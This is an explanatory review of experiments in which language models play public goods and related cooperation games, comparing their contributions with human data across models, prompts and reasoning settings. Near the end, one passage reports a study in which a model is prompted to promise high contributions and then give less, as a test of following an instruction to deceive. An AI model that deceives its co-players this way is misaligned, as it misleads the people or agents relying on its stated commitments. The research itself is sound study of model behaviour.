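# Language-model agents in public goods games and voluntary contribution experiments

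## How a public goods game works and how a language model is made to play it

A public goods game is an experiment in which several players each receive an endowment, usually tokens worth money, and decide how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each gave. Economists use the game to study goods such as public safety, clean water and shared fishing grounds, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them. A player who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share of the pool is free-riding.

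Researchers have run such games with people in laboratories since the late 1970s. In the last few years, they have also run them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for human subjects. Others want to know how the models themselves behave when private and common interests conflict, since people have begun to let such programs spend, donate and vote for them. Both groups take their rules from the earlier human experiments.

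### The payoffs

Suppose that each of n players has an endowment e, that player i contributes xᵢ, and that the experimenter multiplies the pool by m. Under the standard rule, which Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2021), in *Reciprocity or community?*, set out, player i earns

earnings of i = (e − xᵢ) + (m ÷ n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

that is, whatever the player kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pool. The fraction m ÷ n is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor gets back from each token given.

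If four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, the MPCR is 0.4. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used the same endowment, group size and return. The table shows what each player earns when everyone gives either all or nothing.

| Contributions | Each full contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
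| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives 20, three give 0 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| All four give 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If a player's three partners give all their tokens, the player earns 32 tokens by doing the same and 44 by keeping all 20. If the partners give nothing, the player earns 8 by giving everything and 20 by keeping everything. Keeping everything earns 12 more than giving everything whatever the partners do, because each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it earns the player the most against every possible choice by the others. But each token in the pool is worth 1.6 to the group, so four players who all give nothing end with 20 each when they could have had 32.

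Self-interest conflicts with the group's interest only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. In a group of four with a multiplier above 4, players get back more than one token for each token they contribute, so a selfish player contributes everything. With a multiplier below 1, the pool shrinks and nobody has a reason to contribute.

Repeating the game does not change the prediction for selfish players who know when it will end. They give nothing in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence. Knowing this, they have no reason to give in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This assumes that every player is selfish and rational and knows that the others are too. A selfish player who expects partners to give in response to others' giving may profit from giving early on.

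Group size complicates comparisons between experiments, because a larger group with the same multiplier has a lower MPCR. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effects of group size and MPCR by comparing groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups did worse when their size lowered the MPCR, but not when the MPCR was held constant. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found that groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. This is somewhat less surprising given that, at a fixed MPCR, the multiplier rises with group size. At an MPCR of 0.30, one of their settings, the multiplier is 1.2 for four players and 30 for a hundred, so a contribution in the large group does far more good at the same private cost.

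### What people do

In a typical human experiment, as Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson describe it, groups of three to five people play at least ten rounds, hidden from one another by partitions. After each round they see their earnings and what the group contributed. Most experimenters reshuffle the groups after each round so that players can't reciprocate with a particular partner. Players are paid in cash. Fehr and Gächter paid their subjects $34 on average for about two hours.

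People contribute at first, but many end up playing the dominant strategy, which is to give nothing. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt of 12 experiments without punishment, in which average and median contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave close to nothing.

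Most public goods experiments have used students at universities in rich Western countries. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson report one-round games in small-scale societies where the mean contribution ranged from 22 percent among self-sufficient family farmers to 65 percent in close-knit tribal groups that pool their food. In another study, East German students also contributed roughly 22 percent in the first round. The figure of "about half", against which one might judge a language model, therefore mainly describes students in rich Western countries.

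The fall in contributions is better explained by how people respond to others' giving than by their learning the selfish strategy. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr devised a method to measure how far people's giving depends on what others give. About a third of their subjects chose to give nothing however much others gave, while half were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. A 1988 experiment by James Andreoni was evidence against the learning explanation, because cooperation picked up again when he restarted the game.

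*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) applied the method to 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw then made the table binding for one member of each group, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Judging by these tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them as others gave more, and 10 percent fitted no type.

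The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in which their tables mattered more than the share of free-riders. Conditional cooperators mostly match others' contributions only in part. The average table for all the students was close to a straight line, with a contribution of 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token that the others gave on average. Even without free-riders, if everybody followed that line and expected the others to give what they gave in the last round, average contributions would drop from 8 tokens to about 4.4 in the next round and 2.8 in the one after, and would settle near 1.7. Actual contributions fell more slowly, by about 0.6 tokens a round, partly because the students revised their expectations gradually and partly because they gave somewhat more than their tables implied.

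Letting players punish each other reverses the decline in contributions. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds with an added stage, in which players saw each member's contribution and could pay to reduce that member's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. When groups were reshuffled every round, average contributions rose from 3.7 tokens without punishment to 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, they rose from 7.5 to 17.0, and in the final round with punishment 82.5 percent of members gave their whole endowment. If all players were selfish, the threat of punishment should have changed nothing, because punishing costs money and brings none back.

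The students punished a member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below the average of the others. Both the punisher and the punished member lose tokens, so the group gains less than it would from the higher contributions alone.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), the broadest check on these patterns, is a statistical synthesis of 27 studies with 711 groups. Contributions tended to be higher with a higher MPCR, communication between players, constant groups and a positive framing of the choice. They tended to be lower when endowments were unequal, when players were experienced and when players were asked beforehand what they expected of others. Even a harmless-looking question added to the instructions may therefore change how much players contribute.

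### How a model takes part

When a language model plays, a short computer program runs the experiment. It sends the model a text prompt with the rules, including the number of players, the endowment, the multiplier and perhaps the number of rounds, and requests a whole number between 0 and 20. The program extracts this number from the reply and records it as the contribution. It makes a separate request for each player, so that no reply can depend on another from the same round. It then calculates the earnings using the formula above and adds the results to the prompt for the next round.

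A model called in this way retains nothing between requests. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) treats this as an advantage, because one agent can answer several versions of a question without having seen the others. In a repeated game, the prompt therefore has to supply the history. The researcher decides whether it lists every member's contribution or only the total, and whether it covers all earlier rounds or only the last. Conditional cooperation in a model means only that its contribution rises with the contributions listed in the prompt.

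Replies do not always contain a usable number. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reviews early studies of games with models and reprints some of the prompts. One is from an experiment by Brookins and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, played the dictator game. In this game, one player divides a sum with a passive recipient. The prompt ends with a request for only the allocation, not the reasoning. In the same researchers' prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, about 28 percent of the replies gave no clear answer. Discarding such replies may bias the average if the model gives them more often in some conditions than in others.

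Researchers also run each game many times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random, using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the most probable text. Near zero, the model almost always returns its most probable answer. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Horton and colleagues had each of their agents play each dictator game 100 times at a temperature of 1.

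A hundred replies from one model are not like replies from a hundred people. In another experiment by Horton and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the fairness of price rises under various political personas, and about half of the combinations of persona and price produced the same answer all 100 times. A narrow margin of error shows only that the model answers one wording consistently, not how it would answer another. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in ten languages, with ten rephrased scenarios, and with ten scenarios they had asked GPT-4 to write in order to overturn the result. The main pattern held, with some shifts in the translated versions.

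Two safeguards in experiments with human subjects are not automatically present when a model plays. Fischbacher and Gächter started only when every participant had answered ten control questions correctly, so they could be fairly sure that nobody contributed 10 tokens because they had misread a rule. A researcher can ask a model the same questions, but the procedure does not require it. Human subjects are also paid in cash, which gives them a reason to care about the tokens, whereas a model receives no money and its payoff is just a number in the text.

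### What the prompt says about the goal

The tokens are not worth money, so the researcher must either state the player's goal in the prompt or leave it unspecified, and a contribution means something different in each case.

If the prompt gives only the rules, the model's contribution reflects tendencies it acquired in training, which differ between models. Horton and colleagues gave four models, none of them still current, dictator games with no stated goal. Meta's Llama 3 70B leaned towards the selfish option, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leaned towards the option with the larger total for both players. These results show each model's default behaviour, but not what it would do for a user who had asked it to look after their money.

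When researchers instruct a model to care only about its own payoff, the game tests whether it can work out the best contribution and follow the instruction. In a single round, the best contribution is zero. A model that gives 10 tokens has made a mistake or ignored the instruction, so generosity doesn't explain its choice. Giving nothing is poor evidence that a model is selfish, because it was following the instruction. Choices over several rounds are harder to interpret, since a model could contribute early to encourage the others to give later.

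Researchers can also give an agent a persona, or character, to play. Horton and colleagues told some agents to care only about fairness between the players, some only about the total payoff, and some only about their own payoff. With a few exceptions, the models chose accordingly. In the four-player game above, an agent that cares only about the total payoff should give 20, and a selfish one should give nothing. An agent that cares only about fairness should give what it expects the others to give, because equal contributions bring equal earnings at any level. The group's average contribution depends mostly on how many agents of each kind the researcher includes.

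Agents do not always follow their personas so closely. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Phelps and colleagues in which agents built on GPT-3.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a selfish persona still cooperated modestly, and more than those with a competitive one.

### Simulating people and studying models

Horton and colleagues say they want to use models to learn about people, not to study the models' own behavior, so they judge the models against human data. Without personas, the models' choices in the dictator games were quite different from those of the human subjects, so the researchers looked for the mix of personas that came closest to the human choices. For GPT-4o, this mix was 53 percent selfish, 37 percent concerned with the total payoff and 10 percent concerned with fairness. They then tested the fitted mixes on two-stage games that they hadn't used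 for fitting. Across all the models, the mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 without personas. They suggest using such simulations to pilot experiments cheaply, but still want confirmation from real people.

That mix of personas is of little use for predicting how an AI agent would handle a donor's money, because nobody would deploy an agent with a 53 percent chance of being told to be selfish. The behavior without a persona failed as a simulation of people, but it is more relevant to this question. The behavior under instructions that a real user would write is more relevant still.

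The same result can also be a poor forecast of human play but a valid measurement of the model. In the prisoner's dilemma of Brookins and colleagues, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65.4 percent of cases, against 37 percent in a synthesis of human experiments, so its play was a bad forecast of what people do. The figure could still be valid as a measurement of the model, except that the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a human, so it is unclear whether the figure reflects the model's own tendency or its poor guess about people. Phelps and colleagues also found important differences between updates of the same model, so such a measurement applies only to one version at one date.

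Memorized text is a problem both for studies that use models to simulate people and for studies of the models themselves. Horton and colleagues think the original dictator experiment was almost certainly in the training data of the models they tested. A model that repeats published results can look like a good simulation of people and then fail on a new question. In a study of the models themselves, a prompt with four players, 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6 might produce the textbook answer, while a request to make a real donation might produce a different one.

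## How much language models contribute when they play each other

Language models contribute anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything in public goods games, and most do not reduce their contributions round by round as people do. This variation comes partly from the models themselves and partly from their partners, the wording of the prompt and how researchers measure cooperation. Many comparisons change several of these factors at once.

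### Twenty-five models from seven developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) made the widest comparison, with 25 models and 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In the public goods games, four players each contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, with an MPCR of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. The prompt contains the rules, the number of rounds (ten in most games) and a record of earlier rounds, but states no goal, so the results reflect the models' default behavior.

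Affonso published averages over all ten games but no separate figures for public goods. In the table, cooperation is the percentage of rounds in which the model made the cooperative choice. A dash marks a figure missing from the published tables.

| Model | Games | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
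| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 48.4 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 90 | 23.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed strategies. These are short programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Each of these models played each game once against each program. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other cheap models also played one another and themselves, five times per pairing.

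These averages are weak evidence about public goods games in particular. Affonso lists 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and far fewer for most other games. If Opus 4.6 met all 13 in each of the four versions, the prisoner's dilemma accounts for 52 of its 72 games. It is also unclear whether contributing 4 tokens out of 10 counts as cooperation, since each round is classed as either cooperative or not. The supplement describes the pool as multiplied by the MPCR and then shared, which would shrink the pool, so contributing would lower the group's total payoff. Affonso also calls full contribution the best outcome for the group, so the description is probably a mistake, but confirming this would require checking the code.

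The averages also depend on the partners. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after its partner had defected, so its average depends mostly on how often its partners cooperated, which was about 72 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same developer, averaged 39.8 percent, but its partners, which included models like GPT-5 Nano, cooperated only half of the time. If Haiku had kept its response rates (68.5 and 5.1 percent) but played partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about 51 percent of the rounds after the first, instead of 37 percent. That would close almost half the gap to Opus. This estimate is rough because a player that cooperates more also gets more cooperation back from programs such as tit-for-tat.

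The models differ most sharply in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 percent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth, as a selfish player would if it had cooperated only to keep its partners cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 did not cooperate less at the end. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but concedes that the model may not reason backward from the last round. The figures fit both explanations. Models from the same developer also differ, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9 percent in the ninth round to 32.2 percent in the tenth.

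Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. This holds for the cheap models, which all played under the same conditions. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, while Google's Flash models went from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 percent (Gemini 3). The larger models in the table don't follow these trends. Cooperation fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 and recovered with GPT-5.4, and it fell from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who replaces a delegate with its next version therefore can't predict from the developer's name whether cooperation will rise or fall.

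### Contributions over ten rounds

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) is more informative about actual contributions in an ordinary public goods game. The game had four players, ten rounds, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. All four players were copies of one model from Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of downloadable models. Teo used six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied the temperature, the numerical precision, the wording of the prompt and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. There were 360 combinations, with 24 groups in each.

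The table shows average final-round contributions for instruction-trained models given a neutral prompt, which sets no goal. The change per round is an average over all settings for models of that size.

| Players | Tokens given in the final round | Change per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.8 | +0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 13.0 | +0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.5 | +0.19 |
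| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.6 | +0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 12.5 | +0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.0 | +0.15 |
| People | 3.0 | −0.91 |

No combination of settings reproduced the human decline. The steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round, in the 3-billion-parameter model with a prompt that described the other players as rivals. The pattern extends beyond Qwen 2.5. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less.

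Teo explains the flat paths with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason. In the standard example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and names 50 on average. A level-1 player expects that and names 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and names 22, and so on towards zero. People name about 37 on average. Teo calls a player "static" if it settles on a level at the start and keeps it, and "dynamic" if it revises its expectations as it watches the others or reasons backward from the last round.

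In the number contest, Teo infers a model's level of reasoning from its guesses. The evidence that larger models reason further is weak. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which puts it below level 1, and the 3-billion-parameter model's guesses depended on numerical precision. Without those two, the other four sizes fell in the predicted order at three of the five temperatures. Four numbers fall in a given order by chance one time in 24, which is the reported p-value of 0.042.

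For the public goods game, Teo measures how much more a model gives for each extra token from the others. The prompt states what the other three players will each give, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and the model replies 20 times to each amount. The slope of a straight line fitted to the replies was between 0.12 and 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the temperature, between 0.25 and 0.34 for the 7-billion model, and between 0.47 and 0.70 for the 32-billion model. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, the students' average slope was 0.425.

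A steeper slope is better described as stronger conditional cooperation than as deeper reasoning, which is how Teo interprets it. In a single round, giving nothing is the dominant strategy, so a selfish player gives nothing at level 1 and at every higher level. Under the theory, therefore, how closely a player matches the others' contributions doesn't indicate the player's level.

Contributions can also stay flat when every player responds to the others. Suppose that each player gives 4 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the last round. If the group starts at 8 tokens, it stays there. Human groups decline because people's matching line is low; the students' line, for example, leads to contributions of about 1.7 tokens. Teo reports the slopes of the lines but not their intercepts, so one can't tell whether the Qwen groups were static or had settled at a level that their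 own responses sustain.

The evidence on how the end of the game affects contributions is more direct. Teo compared a ten-round game with one that had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, while the smaller models' contributions did not differ between the two. Even a selfish player does better by giving in the open-ended game if its partners give everything until somebody stops. It can expect 32 tokens a round for five rounds, or 160 in all, if it continues to give, compared with 124 if it keeps everything, which earns 44 tokens once and then 20 in each of four expected later rounds.

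But when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at all temperatures but one. Teo concludes that the model responds to the general type of game and doesn't work out what to do in a particular round. That may be right, but the prompt in the appendix is contradictory. It describes a task of ten rounds, lists the results of two, and then announces the final round. Affonso's prompts give the correct round number each time, and several models in that study stopped cooperating in round ten. Teo attributes this difference to those models being more capable, but the clearer prompt may also have contributed.

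### When the partner is a copy

All of Teo's players were copies of one model, but the prompts didn't tell them so. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether what a model is told about its partner affects how it plays. In their two-player games, each player received 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and the multiplier was 1.6, which makes the MPCR 0.8. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Half of the prompts described the partner as another AI agent, and half falsely named the player's own model as the partner. The prompts also told each player to prioritize collective welfare or to maximize its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. The researchers ran 100 games for each pair of instructions under each description.

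In theory, even a selfish player may have a reason to contribute if its partner is a copy, because the copy is likely to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) formalizes this with a similarity b, the probability that a partner's choice follows the player's own. Each token then returns m ÷ n directly and, on average, b times as much through each of the n − 1 partners. Contributing pays if

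(m ÷ n) × (1 + b × (n − 1)) > 1

In Long and Teplica's two-player game, this requires b to be above 0.25. With four players and the same multiplier, b must be above 0.5. Perfect copies would contribute everything in both games.

The next table shows how many more points per round the models gave, on average, when the prompt used their own name. It includes only games in which both players had the same instruction. For the second set of games, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons before each contribution, and no longer repeated in every round who the partner was.

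| Model | Collective, first prompts | Collective, reworded | Neutral, first prompts | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, first prompts | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

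With the first prompts, selfish players gave 2 to 3 points more when told they were playing a copy of themselves. A missing instruction may explain this more simply than the reasoning about similarity just described. The first prompt for selfish players with a named partner tells them to maximize their own payoff in the main text, but the appendix version omits this instruction. If the models received the appendix version, they gave more because nobody had told them to be selfish. The reworded prompts include the instruction in both conditions. With those prompts, the increase nearly vanished for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 and became a decrease for the other two models.

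Players with the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy, and a missing instruction can't explain this because the instruction appears in both versions of their prompt. Long and Teplica suggest that these players may have been wary of defection. This effect also mostly disappeared with the reworded prompts, but three things changed between the two sets of games, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Repeating the partner's name in every round may have had an effect of its own. In one game, Sonnet 4's stated reasons referred to a "SEVENTH reminder" and to an increasingly competitive framing.

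Long and Teplica also had four real copies of each model play together, so the prompt named the true partners. They ran 50 games per condition with an MPCR of 0.4. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named its partners, the opposite of the two-player result. With the selfish instruction, naming the partners made little difference to Sonnet 4's contributions, lowered Llama 4's, and raised Qwen3's by up to 2.5 points. None of GPT-4o's differences was statistically significant. A partner's name can therefore change contributions, but the size and direction of the effect differ between designs.

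### Groups of different models and partners who can leave

Pairs of models do better when both represent text in similar ways. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested all 276 possible pairs of 23 downloadable models, including each model paired with itself. In its public goods game, each player started with $100 and decided in each of five rounds how much to put into a pot, which grew by 30 percent before the two players split it. Each pair played the game at least four times. Each player would end with about $371 if both contributed everything in every round, and with $100 if neither contributed.

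The researchers compared the models' internal responses to the same texts and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The scores ran from 0.11 to 0.92, and the players' final money rose by about 27 percent over that range. Final money is indirect evidence about giving, but a pair can increase its total only by contributing. The association remained after the researchers accounted for the difference between the two players' contributions. In an analysis that pooled this game with three others, it also remained after they accounted for whether the models were identical or from the same family. Nobody can assign similarity at random, so some other shared feature of the models' training could explain the association.

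Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, placed eight agents in a network and let them choose their partners, which most public goods experiments don't allow. Agents could drop connections and form new ones after each of 16 rounds. Every agent started with $1. To cooperate, an agent paid 5 cents for each of its neighbors, and each neighbor received 10 cents. The game has no common pool and the giver gets nothing back from its own contribution, so it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma with several partners than to a standard public goods game.

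The agents ran on four small downloadable models. When all eight agents used the same model, Mistral cooperated in every round and Llama 3 in 86 to 100 percent of rounds, depending on the initial network. Phi-3 cooperated in 32 to 43 percent of rounds and Gemma 3 in 19 to 76 percent. In mixed groups, with two agents per model, the models ranked in much the same order, but Gemma 3 cooperated more than it did when all the agents used it. In the network where its rate had been 19 percent, it rose to 44 percent.

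One network had the highest overall cooperation, which Fardnia and colleagues attribute to its random structure, but the cost of cooperating may explain it equally well. In the mixed groups, agents in that network started with 2.5 neighbors on average, so cooperating cost about 13 cents a round. In the network with the least cooperation, they started with 6.25 neighbors, so cooperating cost about 31 cents, and the rules forced an agent to defect when it ran out of money. The experiment also had no version with fixed connections, so it can't show whether the possibility of losing partners made anyone cooperate more.

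### Comparing the figures

The following results come closest to being comparable, because each is a share of the endowment or of the rounds. "Runs" means games or groups.

| Study | Game | MPCR | Goal in the prompt | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games with 4 players | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in the public goods games | None | 56 to 616 per model | Cooperation in 1.5 to 71.5% of rounds |
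| Teo | 4 copies, 10 rounds | 0.4 | None | 24 per combination of settings | 40 to 78% of the endowment in the final round |
| Long and Teplica | 4 copies, 20 rounds | 0.4 | Collective | 50 | About 80% in later rounds for Qwen3 |
| Long and Teplica | 4 copies, 20 rounds | 0.4 | None | 50 | Near 0 by the end for Llama 4 |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 8 copies, 16 rounds, changing network | 0 | None, own wealth or society's wealth | Several, number not given | Cooperation in 19 to 100% of rounds |

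Differences in giving are most clearly due to the models when the models played under the same conditions. GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's 56.8 percent come from the same games with the same set of opponents. Mistral and Phi-3 also played under the same conditions as each other in the changing networks. Size alone doesn't predict giving, since Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model gave 15.6 tokens in the final round, while the smallest model gave 9.8 and the largest 8.0.

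Other differences come from the experiment's design. Gemma 3's rate was four times as high with one starting network as with another. Prompts also affect cooperation, sometimes in unexpected ways. In Fardnia and colleagues' games, agents cooperated in 65 percent of rounds with a neutral prompt, in 93 percent when told to maximize society's wealth, and in 89 percent when told to maximize their own. A prompt can encourage giving even without an explicit goal. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), players are told that the group earns more when contributions are high and are asked to consider how their choices affect later rounds.

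Comparisons between studies usually mix differences between models with differences between games. Llama 4's contributions fell towards zero, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's stayed at 8 tokens. Both models played in groups of four copies with an MPCR of 0.4 and no stated goal, but the games had different lengths, endowments and prompts, so the contrast can't be attributed to the models alone. To separate the effects, researchers need to run the same models through every combination of conditions. *Coopshift* (2026) does this for group size and MPCR, crossing groups of three and five players with MPCRs from 0.4 to 0.8.

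The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.7. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), it plays eight rounds with five other agents at a multiplier of 1.8. It is prompted to promise high contributions and give less, so its play shows how well it follows an instruction to deceive. The most recent models tested without a stated goal are those in Affonso's study, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those three played only against fixed programs.

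## Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both conclude that such models contribute less to public goods than models that answer directly. The claim matters for delegation because most leading models now reason this way. The results support the narrower claim that reasoning usually lowered contributions when the prompt stated no goal. Even then, the drop ranged from 6 to 98 percentage points, and one reasoning model never free-rode in 15 rounds of play.

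### One round with and without reasoning

In Li and Shirado's game, four players each have 100 points and either contribute or keep them all. The pool doubles, so the MPCR is 0.5, and a player who keeps the points earns 50 more in that round whatever the others do. The prompt includes no goal and leaves it uncertain whether the players will meet again.

The first experiment used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, with 100 trials per condition. The model contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps, and it contributed in 33 percent of trials with 15 steps. In the reflection condition, the model saw its first answer and gave a revised one, which cut the rate by 57.7 percent, to roughly 40 percent of trials.

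The chain-of-thought result is good evidence that reasoning caused the drop, since the model and the game stayed the same. The reflection result is weaker evidence because asking a model to revise its answer may suggest that the answer was wrong. With only two options, a model that had chosen to contribute could change its answer only by keeping the points. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have needed to test reflection on a model that usually keeps its points.

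In their second experiment, Li and Shirado compared five pairs of models, again running 100 trials of each game with each model. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
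| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same model, extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3 30B | Same model, extended thinking | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

Giving fell with reasoning in every pair and every game. Three of the pairs consist of separate models that may also differ in other parts of their training, though Li and Shirado assume that each pair shares similar training data and architecture. The Claude and Qwen pairs are cleaner comparisons because each is one model with reasoning switched off or on. Claude's contribution rate fell by 6 percentage points and Qwen's by 64. DeepSeek V3 kept its points in most trials even without extended reasoning.

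The researchers also tested whether models would pay to penalize others. With reasoning, all five became less willing, by 9 to 39 points, to punish a partner who had given nothing in return for a gift. But DeepSeek and Claude became slightly more likely to punish a player who had taken points from a third party, so reasoning didn't reduce all costly social behavior.

In the third experiment, groups of four played ten rounds in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, including groups with only one model. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to be gains above the endowments. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the largest possible gain is 4,000. If so, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98 percent of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19 percent.

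Li and Shirado conclude that o1 responds to circumstances and does not defect unconditionally. In mixed groups, o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at 57.5 percent and settled below 50 percent. In their preliminary test, o1 also contributed more often when its endowment was larger.

### A choice between two institutions

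Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players choose the rules they play under. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions and contributes 0 to 20 tokens to that institution's pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the institution's members. In the sanctioning institution, members then see what the others gave and can use a separate budget of 20 tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent adds 1 token to another member's earnings or removes 3. The other institution has no such stage.

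An agent's return on contributing depends on how many agents are in its institution. If all seven join the same one, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23. It rises to 0.53 with three members and 0.8 with two. An agent alone in an institution gets back 1.6 tokens for each token it gives, so even a selfish agent should contribute everything.

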